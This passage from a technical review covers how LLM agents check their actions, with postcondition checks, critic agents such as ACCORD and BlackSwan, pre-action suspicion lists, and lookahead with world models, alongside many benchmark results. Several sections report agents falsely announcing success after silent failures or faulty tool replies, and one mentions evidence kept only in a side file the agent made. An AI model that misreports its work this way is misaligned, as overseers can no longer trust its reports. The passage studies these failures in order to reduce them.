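Information-seeking actions made up 46% to 80% of all actions, depending on the model and the benchmark, so the comparison often covers less than half of the agent's actions. Zhu and colleagues listed the information-seeking actions by hand, which is easy in a game with few commands. When the agent labeled the actions itself on ALFWorld, its labels matched the list more than 99% of the time. Labeling may be harder in a real terminal, where running a program's tests gives the agent information but can also change files.

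The comparison itself can be wrong. It agreed almost perfectly with human labels in the text games, but the games' replies are short stock sentences. Embeddings may be less reliable when two outcomes differ only in a number, such as freeing 60 gigabytes instead of 6.

Images were harder. The model judged correctly in 87% of the cases where the action had failed and left the scene unchanged, but in only 65% of those where the action had changed something and the model had to decide whether the change was the intended one.

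*PreAct* (2026), which shares only its name with the system of Fu and colleagues, uses a similar check for computer tasks that an agent has done before. It stores a program for the task, along with a description of how the screen should look after each action. As long as the screen matches, the program runs without calling the model. At the first mismatch, the agent takes over and reasons about what to do.

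### When the tool's reply is wrong

Comparing a prediction with a tool's reply works only if the reply reflects what happened. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection times out. Either the payment went through and the reply got lost, or the payment never happened. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that the agent sees the same timeout in both cases but needs to act differently. If it retries in the first case, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't retry in the second, the bill stays unpaid. Better reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice, because the agent can't tell from the timeout which case it is in.

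One remedy is to check a postcondition, something that should be true of the system if the action worked. For the payment, the agent or a program around it would check the account to see whether the money has left.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested such checks in a simulation with four kinds of fault. A tool call could time out after taking effect, take effect only partly, show its effect late, or conflict with a change by another process. After an unclear reply, a program checked the real state before it allowed a retry. The check could return "unknown" as well as true or false, because an update that is not yet visible may still appear.

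In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the check raised the success rate from 64% to 100%, with 25 runs for each method. In a second task, recording an invoice, the agent nearly always succeeded with or without the check. But the check reduced the share of runs with a duplicated action from 76% to 20%, which can't be seen from the success rate alone.

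The baseline was weak because its agent had instructions to retry without checking. In a separate test, checking alone did about as well as checking and then retrying, so most of the benefit came from the check.

A postcondition has to cover the whole intended effect. If the program checked only that the invoice had a row in the table, it would accept a row with the wrong amount. Someone who knows the task has to write the condition, which takes work for every new tool.

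Wang measured how often agents made false claims at the end of a task when tools wrongly reported success or failure. Postcondition checks reduced the rate of false claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points across three models. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough in its reports to avoid these errors. When a tool did only part of a job but reported doing more, the average reduction was 51.9 points. These figures cover only cases where a fault had occurred, and Wang did not measure how common such faults are in practice.

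*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) covers agents that do computer-aided design tasks. Agents that worked in a single pass announced success in 153 of 156 attempts, and 22 attempts were silent failures, in which the result was wrong and nothing flagged it. When agents had to measure the result before announcing success, silent failures fell to 5 of 156, and the share of announced successes that were real rose from 64% to 96%. These agents could also use tools over several turns, so measuring may not explain the whole improvement.

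An agent's own account of its work can bias a check of that work. *StateAct* (2026) describes a separate checker that receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's plan or its reasons for thinking the task is finished. The checker has to find the file or database the task refers to, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made.

Some checks need no prediction from the agent. A tool can report success without answering the request, for example by returning an empty list or ignoring a filter. *ToolGate* (2026) catches empty lists with postconditions. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a program that sends two extra queries after each filtered count to test whether the numbers fit together. If they don't, it withholds the doubtful values and tells the agent which other tool could redo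 the step.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) used a program that learned rules for normal replies from sessions without faults, such as a certain value always being positive. When a reply broke a rule, the agent received a notice naming the problem and listing other tools it could use. On 80 difficult tasks with planted faults, the notices raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

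Noticing a mismatch does little to help an agent that does not know what else to try. Without the list of tools, agents that received the notice did no better than agents that received none, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points.

The program also missed many faults modelled on real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 that showed up in structured values, such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text.

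### What the comparison cannot catch

All these comparisons come after the action, so if an action cannot be undone, the agent has to check its assumptions beforehand.

A correct prediction is also weak evidence that the plan was right. *Q-Reflector* (2026), a system that reviews each step of an agent operating a phone, checks separately whether the action had its intended effect and whether it was a valid step towards the user's goal. If two contacts share a name, an agent might tap the wrong one and still see a conversation open, as it predicted.

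Computer-use tools can make it easy to confuse carrying out an action with achieving its intended result. In the system described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a tick next to a desktop action means only that the system carried it out as asked. The tool also returns a new picture of the window, which the agent has to use to judge whether the action had the intended result. To check a saved result, the system reads the file back from disk.

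The same model usually writes both the plan and the prediction, so one false belief can affect both. If an agent deletes old archives because it wrongly believes each has a second copy, free space will grow as it predicted, and the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

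## Listing what could go wrong and checking it before acting

Comparing a prediction with the result comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of an archive. To prevent such a loss, the agent has to think of the possible problem and check for it before it runs the command.

### Why irreversible actions need contingencies beforehand

One example from Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, shows what an agent gains by considering several outcomes in advance. The agent can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing ice or in 20 steps by going around it. The ice breaks half the time, and the agent is then stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. If the chance of falling in is *p*, the average is 10 + 40*p*,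 and crossing is faster on average only when *p* is below 25%. An agent that considers only a successful crossing will always choose the ice.

In the second example, two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked. A wrong guess adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. The check helps only if the plan can branch on the result. If the plan is a fixed sequence of actions, the agent can't use what the switch shows, so the visit looks like 2 wasted steps.

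In general, a check is worth making when the probability of a problem, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, is greater than the effort of checking. In the door example, checking takes 2 steps and saves 0.5 × 8 = 4 on average. If an action could destroy the only copy of a customer database, a one-second query is worth running first, even if that outcome is unlikely.

An agent that watches each result closely still needs to think ahead, because some damage produces no feedback. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested cooking plans in a simulated kitchen that tracks things like contamination. It counted latent failures, which are errors that block nothing when they occur but spoil the result later. For example, cutting salad vegetables on a board that has just held raw chicken contaminates them, and no later step can undo that.

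When GPT-5.4 wrote whole plans without feedback, each plan averaged 1.75 errors that blocked an action and 1.11 latent failures. A ReAct agent that saw the state of the kitchen after every step averaged only 0.06 blocking errors, but 1.98 latent failures. Lu and colleagues attribute the increase in latent failures to the extra actions the agent took while replanning, which created more opportunities for hidden hazards.

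### If-then plans and suspicions

An agent can prepare for a problem in two ways. It can write an if-then plan, such as restarting the backup program if the free space does not grow. It can also list suspicions, which are reasons the action may already be wrong, stated so that an observation could settle them. With the nearly full disk, the agent might suspect that one of the archives is the only copy of the customer database, and it can test this by looking for other copies.

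An if-then plan takes effect only after the action, so it helps only if the problem can still be fixed by then. If the agent checks for a suspected problem beforehand, it can cancel the action. However, some problems can't be checked in advance, such as the network failing during a payment, and the agent can prepare for those only with an if-then plan.

In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early agent that prepared backup actions. After GPT-4 proposed an action on a web page, a follow-up prompt began "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:" and the model supplied an alternative. The agent stored the alternatives, took the first action, and judged whether the result fitted its current subtask. If not, it went back to the earlier page and tried a stored alternative. When it had to find a picture frame among several orders from the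 same month, it opened one order and kept the others as backups.

On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, this agent succeeded on 23.5% after seven rounds of attempts. An agent that searched a tree of possible actions succeeded on 22.7%, or about six fewer tasks, and one that planned and acted without backups succeeded on 19.8%. The agent with backups had a clearer advantage in replanning, revising its whole plan 0.64 times per task, compared with 1.16 for tree search and 2.03 for the agent without backups.

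The prompt had the agent propose another action but not list what might go wrong, so the "if" part of the plan was always the same. The method also requires that the agent can go back. The agent can easily return to an earlier page, but this does not cancel an order it has already placed.

Later agents write more explicit branches. In *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an agent can divide a household task into subgoals and join them with a fallback rule, which tries each subgoal in order until one succeeds. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the system completed 61% of tasks on one benchmark, against 31% for ReAct, when both had a memory of where objects were. But ReAcTree also split up the task and retrieved examples for each subgoal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fallbacks helped. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, recommends including fallback branches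 in the initial plan for critical tasks, but doesn't test this.

A fallback also starts only when the agent notices a failure, so it doesn't protect against hidden ones. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead had an agent criticise its whole plan before starting. The agent checked the plan against three common mistakes drawn from earlier runs: not verifying every constraint, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources superficially. With GPT-4.1, the system solved 58.2% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and outperformed every system it was compared with. It could also replan during execution, which may account for part of the gain.

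### Looking for evidence that supports an action

A critic that only thinks about an action can make the same mistakes about the environment as the agent. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the critic, a second agent, access to the environment. Whenever the main agent proposes an action that would change something, the critic pauses the action, rereads the record, and makes read-only queries to fill any gaps. It then approves or rejects the action based on whether it fits the task and the facts. If the critic rejects the action, the main agent receives the evidence and tries again.

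Suppose a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items. If the agent simply places the order, it will buy those as well. It can find the problem by listing the cart's contents before ordering.

Jiang and colleagues tested ACCORD on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including email and payments, that hold a fictional user's data. On the harder of AppWorld's two test sets, ACCORD raised the share of tasks completed from 42.0% to 62.6% with GPT-5-mini and from 73.4% to 84.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

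Most of the GPT-5-mini gain came from instructions telling the main agent to explore first and to inspect real content instead of guessing. Without the second agent, these instructions raised the score to 60.4%. The second agent contributed more on the easier test set, where it raised the score from 72.0% to 78.0%.

When GPT-5-mini criticised each of its own proposed actions by reasoning alone, without queries, its score fell to 40.1% on the harder AppWorld set and from 70.6% to 62.4% on ALFWorld. The model often made false assumptions about the environment and then confidently rejected actions because of them. Stronger models may do better. In Lu and colleagues' kitchen, one round of self-criticism against a checklist reduced GPT-5.4's failures from 2.86 to 1.62 per plan.

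Even a critic that usually recognises failures can make an agent worse, because its warnings may not lead to better actions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that critics with high accuracy in offline tests lowered success by up to 26 percentage points when they intervened. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, and a critic flags 18 of the 20 failures and 8 of the 80 successes. If intervening turns a fifth of the flagged failures into successes but half of the flagged successes into failures, the agent gains 3.6 tasks on average and loses 4.

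### Looking for evidence against an action

A wrong action can also pass every check for supporting evidence. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of splitting last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. An agent can confirm the amount and the names on the invitation, yet miss a message in which one guest cancelled. If the bill is $120 and the invitation names four people, the agent will charge each of them $30, when the three who attended owe $40 each.

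Their system, BlackSwan, has the agent look for evidence that its proposed action is wrong. Actions that only read information run immediately. For any other action, the same model goes through five steps:

1. It predicts what the action will do, for example that it will charge each of the four people who attended a quarter of the bill. The prediction covers only this action and comes before any new queries.
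2. It lists up to five suspicions, such as that somebody on the invitation did not attend. The prompt suggests five kinds to look for: the wrong object, an incomplete set, a wrong value, a hidden fact about the environment, and a part of the request that the action does not satisfy. Each suspicion must name the part of the action or task it concerns.
3. The list is now fixed. The model cannot drop or reword a suspicion once it starts looking at evidence.
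4. It tests the suspicions with read-only queries, for example by searching the user's messages for a cancellation. It then marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred, which means that no available query can settle it.
5. If the model has confirmed any suspicion, it drafts a new action, which goes through the same steps. Otherwise the action runs.

One AppWorld task shows the difference from ACCORD. The agent had to disable the phone alarms for meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. With both systems, the agent searched for "cancel meeting" and found two cancellations. In ACCORD, after the agent had disabled two alarms, a second agent searched for "cancel", found the same two meetings and approved the work as complete.

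BlackSwan predicted that this step would disable two alarms, matching the two cancellations found. One of its suspicions was that other people might have cancelled in different words. A search for phrases such as "cannot make" found an email titled "Skip this time?", and the agent disabled the third alarm too.

An agent can also fail by leaving out a required action, and checking the actions it proposes will not reveal the omission. BlackSwan therefore checks for unfinished parts of the task when the agent is about to declare it finished. It missed 16.1 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

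### Results on AppWorld

With Qwen3.5-27B writing a thinking trace, BlackSwan completed 84.7% of tasks on the harder AppWorld set, compared with 58.4% for ReAct. The best baseline result was the 69.8% that Jiang and colleagues reported for ACCORD.

BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD is about 21 points when both have one worked example in the prompt, and about 13 points when ACCORD has three. Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its description because its code was not public. Their version completed 63.5% of tasks with one example and 71.9% with three.

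They also tested three other models on the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and BlackSwan's cost as a multiple of ReAct's, counting both input and output tokens.

| Model | ReAct | ACCORD, rebuilt | BlackSwan | Cost of BlackSwan relative to ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4 | 63.5 | 84.7 | 9.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 2.3 |
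| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 8.9 |

BlackSwan helped all four models, while ACCORD lowered the scores of two. BlackSwan's gain was smallest for GLM-5.3-Flash, which already did well without checks. On WebShop, BlackSwan raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. On ALFWorld, ReAct already succeeded on 98.8% of tasks, which left almost no room for improvement.

### Why the suspicions have to be fixed first

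BlackSwan differs from ACCORD in several ways, so the overall results don't show which difference matters. Oh and colleagues therefore separately varied whether the model looked for evidence for or against the action and whether it wrote a fixed list before testing. The table gives the percentage of harder AppWorld tasks that Qwen3.5-27B completed without a thinking trace.

| | Fixed list | No fixed list |
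|---|---|---|
| Looks for evidence against the action | 81.6 | 72.7 |
| Looks for evidence for the action | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for evidence against the action, rather than for support, added 5.6 points when the model had a fixed list but only 0.1 when it didn't. The list added 8.9 points when the model looked for evidence against the action and 3.4 when it looked for support.

A likely explanation is that each feature makes up for a weakness in the other. A model that raises and tests doubts at the same time tends to raise only those that look easy to settle, and it can drop a difficult one without giving a verdict. Even when looking for problems, it may therefore check little more than a model looking for supporting evidence. Oh et al. compare the fixed list to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a hypothesis before they collect data.

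A fixed list does not help much if it has the wrong questions. In the dinner bill example, a list of conditions that support the action might contain only the amount and the names on the invitation. The model would check both thoroughly and still overcharge the guests. The list must also include the possibility that somebody cancelled, and the model must not be able to skip that check.

In the main experiment without thinking traces, BlackSwan's score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs, so the gain of 3.4 points could be due to chance. The gain of 8.9 points is harder to explain that way.

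None of the experiments, including those in the appendix, removes only the prediction step from BlackSwan, so how much that step contributes is unknown. It may help by exposing an assumption, as it did with the two alarms.

The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary. They also tested the two parts separately. The table shows failures per plan, and its last column counts a subset of the latent failures.

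| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Blocking errors | Latent failures | Irreversible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Predict state changes only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Check for hazards only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Predicting the effects of actions prevented many blocking errors but no latent failures. The model could correctly predict that the vegetables would be on the cutting board without considering that the board was contaminated. Checking for hazards halved the latent failures. Adding predictions reduced them further but made almost no difference to the irreversible ones. This suggests that an agent about to do something irreversible benefits mainly from asking what could be wrong. However, the test covered one model and 100 recipes, and the model had no environment to query.

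### Cost, rejections and ambiguous instructions

On three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as ReAct, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The 1.5 figure counts only the tokens the model generated, while the 9.4 figure also includes the price of its input. At the common price Oh and colleagues used, each additional completed task cost about $1.50 with Qwen3.5-27B and about $5.40 with GLM-5.3-Flash, which had fewer failures left to prevent.

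BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, while ACCORD rejected 8.4%. These rates do not measure how many of the rejected actions were wrong. But BlackSwan's rejections of the action that ends a task were well targeted. It rejected that action in 20.7% of the tasks that eventually failed and only 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of the tasks that failed and 4.1% of those that succeeded.

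The systems also differed in how widely they searched. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, compared with 11.3% of BlackSwan's, none of the system's checks had read anything from the app where the error was.

Both systems can run an action without proof that it is right. ACCORD's instructions are to approve when the evidence is unclear, and BlackSwan runs an action when the remaining suspicions about it are deferred. BlackSwan also allows at most three redrafts per step, and the last one runs even if the model has confirmed a suspicion about it. Running the last redraft regardless keeps the agent from getting stuck in a simulation, but it would be a poor rule for deleting files or sending money.

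This weakness matters when instructions are ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to delete "old" backups without saying how old, the agent can't find out what the user meant by running a query. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that BlackSwan may raise the same doubt about successive drafts, which adds work without resolving the doubt. They suggest that the agent ask the user when a doubt recurs.

### Refusing an action when its target cannot be verified

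An ordinary program can do some checks without a prediction or a second call to a language model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested programs that inspect an action and block it if they cannot verify its target.

For terminal commands, the program checks that the syntax is valid, that the tool exists, and that the tool's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It typically took under 3 milliseconds.

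All the false alarms came from options that the tool accepted but the program failed to find in the help text. The syntax and tool checks caused no false alarms and caught half of the invalid commands. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking a command only when it fails one of those two checks, and warning the agent about doubtful options. If the program also ignores the most ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fall to 7.0% and the program still catches as many invalid commands.

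When an agent edits code, safety depends on how it specifies the location. If it gives line numbers and the file has since shifted by one line, the edit goes in the wrong place. This silently corrupted 99.1% of files in a test with 640 edits. If the agent instead quotes the code to be replaced, the program applying the edit can refuse when it finds no match or more than one. With exact matching, no edit went in the wrong place, but only 17.6% succeeded after changes to the file's indentation or line positions.

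Looser matching raised the success rate to 97.7%, but the remaining 2.3% of edits went to the wrong place without warning. For edits with several parts, this error rate rose to 39%. A version that required a long enough quotation and refused ambiguous matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

These tests covered individual commands and edits, so they do not show how much the checks would help an agent complete whole tasks. The programs also check only whether an action is valid and has a clear target. A command to delete every archive more than 90 days old would pass, even if one of the archives were the only copy of a customer database. A developer could add a rule against deleting any file without a verified second copy, but would have to think of that danger first.

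## Simulating several actions and choosing among them

An agent that checks one proposed action can reject it, but then has to find a better one. If it predicts the results of several actions before acting, it can compare them and take the most promising. Researchers call this lookahead.

### How lookahead works

One turn of lookahead has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a few candidate actions.
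2. A world model predicts what each would do. The world model may be the agent's own language model, a separately trained one, or a copy of the environment.
3. A scorer, often the same language model again, rates each predicted result for progress and risk.
4. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest score.
5. It observes the real result and starts again from there.

Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk considers three ways to free 50 gigabytes, and the scorer rates results from 0 to 100.

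| Candidate | True result | Score it deserves | Predicted result | Score it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete archives more than 90 days old | Frees 60 GB, destroys the only copy of a database | 5 | Frees 60 GB, loses nothing | 95 |
| Move the archives to another disk | Frees 60 GB after an hour of copying | 80 | The same | 80 |
| Clear the browser's cache | Frees 3 GB | 20 | The same | 20 |

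The agent deletes the database because the first of its three predictions is wrong, even though the other two are right and the scorer rates all three sensibly. If the first prediction had also been right, the agent would have moved the archives instead.

Small errors do less harm. Suppose each candidate's score is within ε points of the correct score for its true result. The chosen action may then be scored up to ε points too high and the best candidate up to ε points too low, so the chosen action is at most 2ε points worse than the best candidate. In the example, the best candidate's correct score is 60 points above the runner-up's, so errors below 30 points could not have changed the choice, but the false prediction put a score off by 90. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this bound that also counts the loss when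 the best action is not among the candidates.

A longer list of candidates is more likely to include a good action, but also more likely to include a bad action that scores well. If each bad candidate independently has a 10% chance of outscoring the best one, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two bad candidates and 52% with seven.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports a case in which a wrong prediction changed an agent's choice. In one ALFWorld task, Llama-3.1-8B had to examine a CD under a desk lamp and was already standing at the garbage can that held the CD. Without predictions, it scored taking the CD highest, at 7.34 out of 9, and going to the garbage can at 6.82. It then predicted that going to the garbage can would bring it there and reveal the CD, which raised that action's score to 7.47 and put it first. With the game's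 real reply, "Nothing happens", in place of the prediction, the score fell to 5.04.

### From tree search to predictive paths

RAP, an early system from *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), used one language model as both agent and world model. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the model proposed a move, such as picking up the orange block, and then described the new arrangement. RAP explored these imagined moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and spends more effort on those that have scored well. The search relied on the model's predictions, without any real observations.

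Web agents searched less deeply and returned to the real page after each action. WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), prompts a language model to predict the result of each candidate action and then scores the predictions. It was four to five times more efficient than searching a tree of real pages, which requires going back to earlier pages and is often impractical on live websites. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that WebDreamer's results got worse when it predicted further ahead.

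WMA, another web agent from 2024, uses a world model trained to describe only what an action would change on the page. A separate value function scores the description. Chen and Chen recount that in the WMA experiments, an agent could do worse with a world model that was only prompted, rather than trained, than with no world model. The same agent chose far better when it saw the true outcomes.

In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides how many steps to look ahead. It simulates a single sequence of that length, looks for problems in it, and then chooses its real action. In tests of fixed lengths, success peaked at three steps, while the predictions became less accurate with every step. Agents that chose the length themselves succeeded more often and used fewer tokens.

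The predictive-path agent of Lu, Gao and colleagues compares up to eight candidates, each simulated for one step. An evaluator gives candidate *k* a cost $C_k$ between 0 and 100, and the system turns the costs into weights:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-C_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-C_j/\lambda}}.$$

With λ set to 10, a candidate with a cost of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cost of 40. The language model receives the weights in a final call and picks an action. It chose a top-weighted candidate 78% to 84% of the time and occasionally wrote a new action instead. The system also stores which actions worked and how the environment responded to them.

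The table shows success rates for these systems and for a simpler five-candidate planner that Huang and colleagues built with a fine-tuned world model.

| System | Model and benchmark | Without lookahead | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o, Online-Mind2Web | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| Five-candidate planner | GPT-4o, WebShop | 19.0 | 26.5 |
| Imagine-then-Plan | Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 19.3 | 41.4 |
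| Predictive paths | Gemma 4 26B, ALFWorld | 20.1 | 65.7 |
| Predictive paths | GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 38.8 | 64.9 |
| Predictive paths | Qwen3.5-9B, ScienceWorld | 34.4 | 32.2 |

Simulating several actions takes much more computation and time per step. The five-candidate planner makes seven model calls per step, while ReAct makes one. The predictive-path agent took 6.72 seconds per step, compared with 0.51 for ReAct.

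Comparing candidates accounts for only a small part of the largest gain. The predictive-path agent still solved 60.4% of the ALFWorld tasks with Gemma 4 when it considered a single candidate, so almost nine tenths of its advantage over ReAct came from other parts of the system. The agent did no better with sixteen candidates than with eight. Switching off its memories lowered its success rate from 65.7% to 56.7%.

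The baselines were also weak. ReAct with Qwen3.5-9B solved 14.9% of ALFWorld tasks in this test, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 92% with the same model. The set-up can evidently affect the success rate more than lookahead does.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

If inaccurate predictions were the only problem, an agent with a perfect simulator should do better than one without. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that can process images. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes, finding objects in a 3D home, controlling a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a figure pushes boxes onto marked squares. The simulator was a copy of the environment in its current state, so an agent could try actions there without affecting the real environment.

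In one condition the agents did not know about the simulator, in another they could use it when they wanted, and in a third they were told to simulate actions before taking them. The table gives the average success rates. Its last two columns show the average number of turns per episode that the agents spent on real actions, which is total turns minus simulator calls.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Compulsory | Real turns, no simulator | Real turns, compulsory |
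|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
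| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

Optional access to the simulator helped only the two GPT-5 models, by one or two points, which could be chance. Six models did worse with it. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of its episodes and Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of its own, so neither rare nor frequent use brought a clear benefit.

Requiring models to use the simulator made every model worse overall and lowered the average across models on all four tasks. But each episode ended after 15 turns, and in the published procedure simulated turns count toward that limit. GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 of its 14 turns in the simulator, leaving two to act, so it may have failed mainly because it ran out of turns. The average number of steps rose from between 7 and 10 without the simulator to between 11 and 14 with compulsory use, although Qian and colleagues considered the numbers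 similar across conditions.

On the frozen lake task, GPT-5's success rate rose from 0.77 without the simulator to 0.89 when simulation was optional and 0.91 when it was compulsory. GPT-5 needed fewer than six turns even with compulsory simulation. But GPT-5-mini's success rate on the same task fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it had to simulate.

The turn limit does not explain every loss. With optional access, GPT-4o called the simulator only about once in three episodes and took as many real turns as before, but its success still fell from 0.40 to 0.36. The drop is small, though, and each model attempted each task only once per condition.

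Episodes with more simulator calls also succeeded less often. An agent stuck on a hard task has more reason to keep simulating, so the extra calls may not have caused the failures, although each call does use up a turn.

### How the agents misused it

Qian and colleagues compared runs with and without the simulator to find out why it helped or hurt. GPT-4o labelled the causes, and its main label agreed with human judgement in 82% of 60 cases.

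Agents often simulated only the guess they already favoured. If that guess is wrong, the simulation can still return a plausible result and make the agent more confident, when simulating an alternative would have shown it something better. Agents also misread results or overrode them with their own reasoning. In the action tasks, many kept simulating and replanning without making progress.

The instructions may have encouraged the agents to ignore the simulator by describing its output as "predictive, not authoritative", although in these tasks the output came from a copy of the real environment.

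A separate test used questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Unclear requests often produced ambiguous scenes. Accuracy hardly changed when models could choose whether to use the simulator, and GPT-5 never used it.

As one remedy, Qian and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate several hypotheses and compare them, much as lookahead systems do. They also suggest training agents to decide when to simulate. However, *Internalizing the Future* (2026) warns that a model trained only on the format of foresight learns to imitate it without predicting reliably.

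### A fixed procedure with true and false predictions

Giving an agent a simulator tests different skills from giving it simulated results. An agent that has the option of using a simulator must decide what to simulate and when to stop. In a fixed lookahead procedure, a program makes those decisions, and the model only has to judge the results.

Chen and Chen tested the fixed procedure on 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, each with four candidate actions. A planning program with access to the location of everything identified the best action. The scorer received each candidate with a note, and only the content of the notes varied. The table shows how often the top-scoring action was the best one.

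| Note on each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its own predictions, swapped between candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

Providing the true results raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so these models could use correct foresight when a procedure supplied it for every option. This supports the view that Qian and colleagues' agents struggled to control the simulator, but the comparison is indirect because the models differed and ALFWorld uses text instead of images.

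The models' own predictions made no difference, probably because they contained little the scorer could use. The swapped notes show that the scorer did read the predictions. When the two larger models recognised an impossible action, their scorer had usually already ranked it last. Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions.

Predictions from a better-informed model helped. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose to 72.6% when it used predictions from Qwen3.8-27B, while Qwen's fell to 82.1% when it used Llama's. Using one model as both simulator and scorer therefore loses much of the potential benefit, at least for a single decision.

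Over whole games, the results were different. The next table gives the percentage of 134 games that two of the models solved.

| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Score several candidates without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Add a reminder of earlier observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Add the model's own predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Add the true results | 88.8 | 77.6 |

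With Qwen, the model's own predictions worked as well as the true results. But when the agent followed a prediction that an object would be in a certain place, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mainly restate for the scorer what the agent has already seen, which is useful once the history is long. For example, the agent returned less often to places it had already searched.

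The measured benefit for Gemma depends on the baseline. Scoring candidate actions along with Gemma's own predictions of their results raised success by six points over scoring the actions alone, but the full procedure still did no better than acting directly.

### Newer models and conflicting results

Nobody seems to have directly repeated the three-condition experiment on newer models. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test, which used Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5.4-mini with imperfect world models. Imagine-then-Plan did worse than having no world model in seven of eight combinations of model, benchmark and agent type. An agent whose world model drew on a fixed library of earlier results did worse in all eight.

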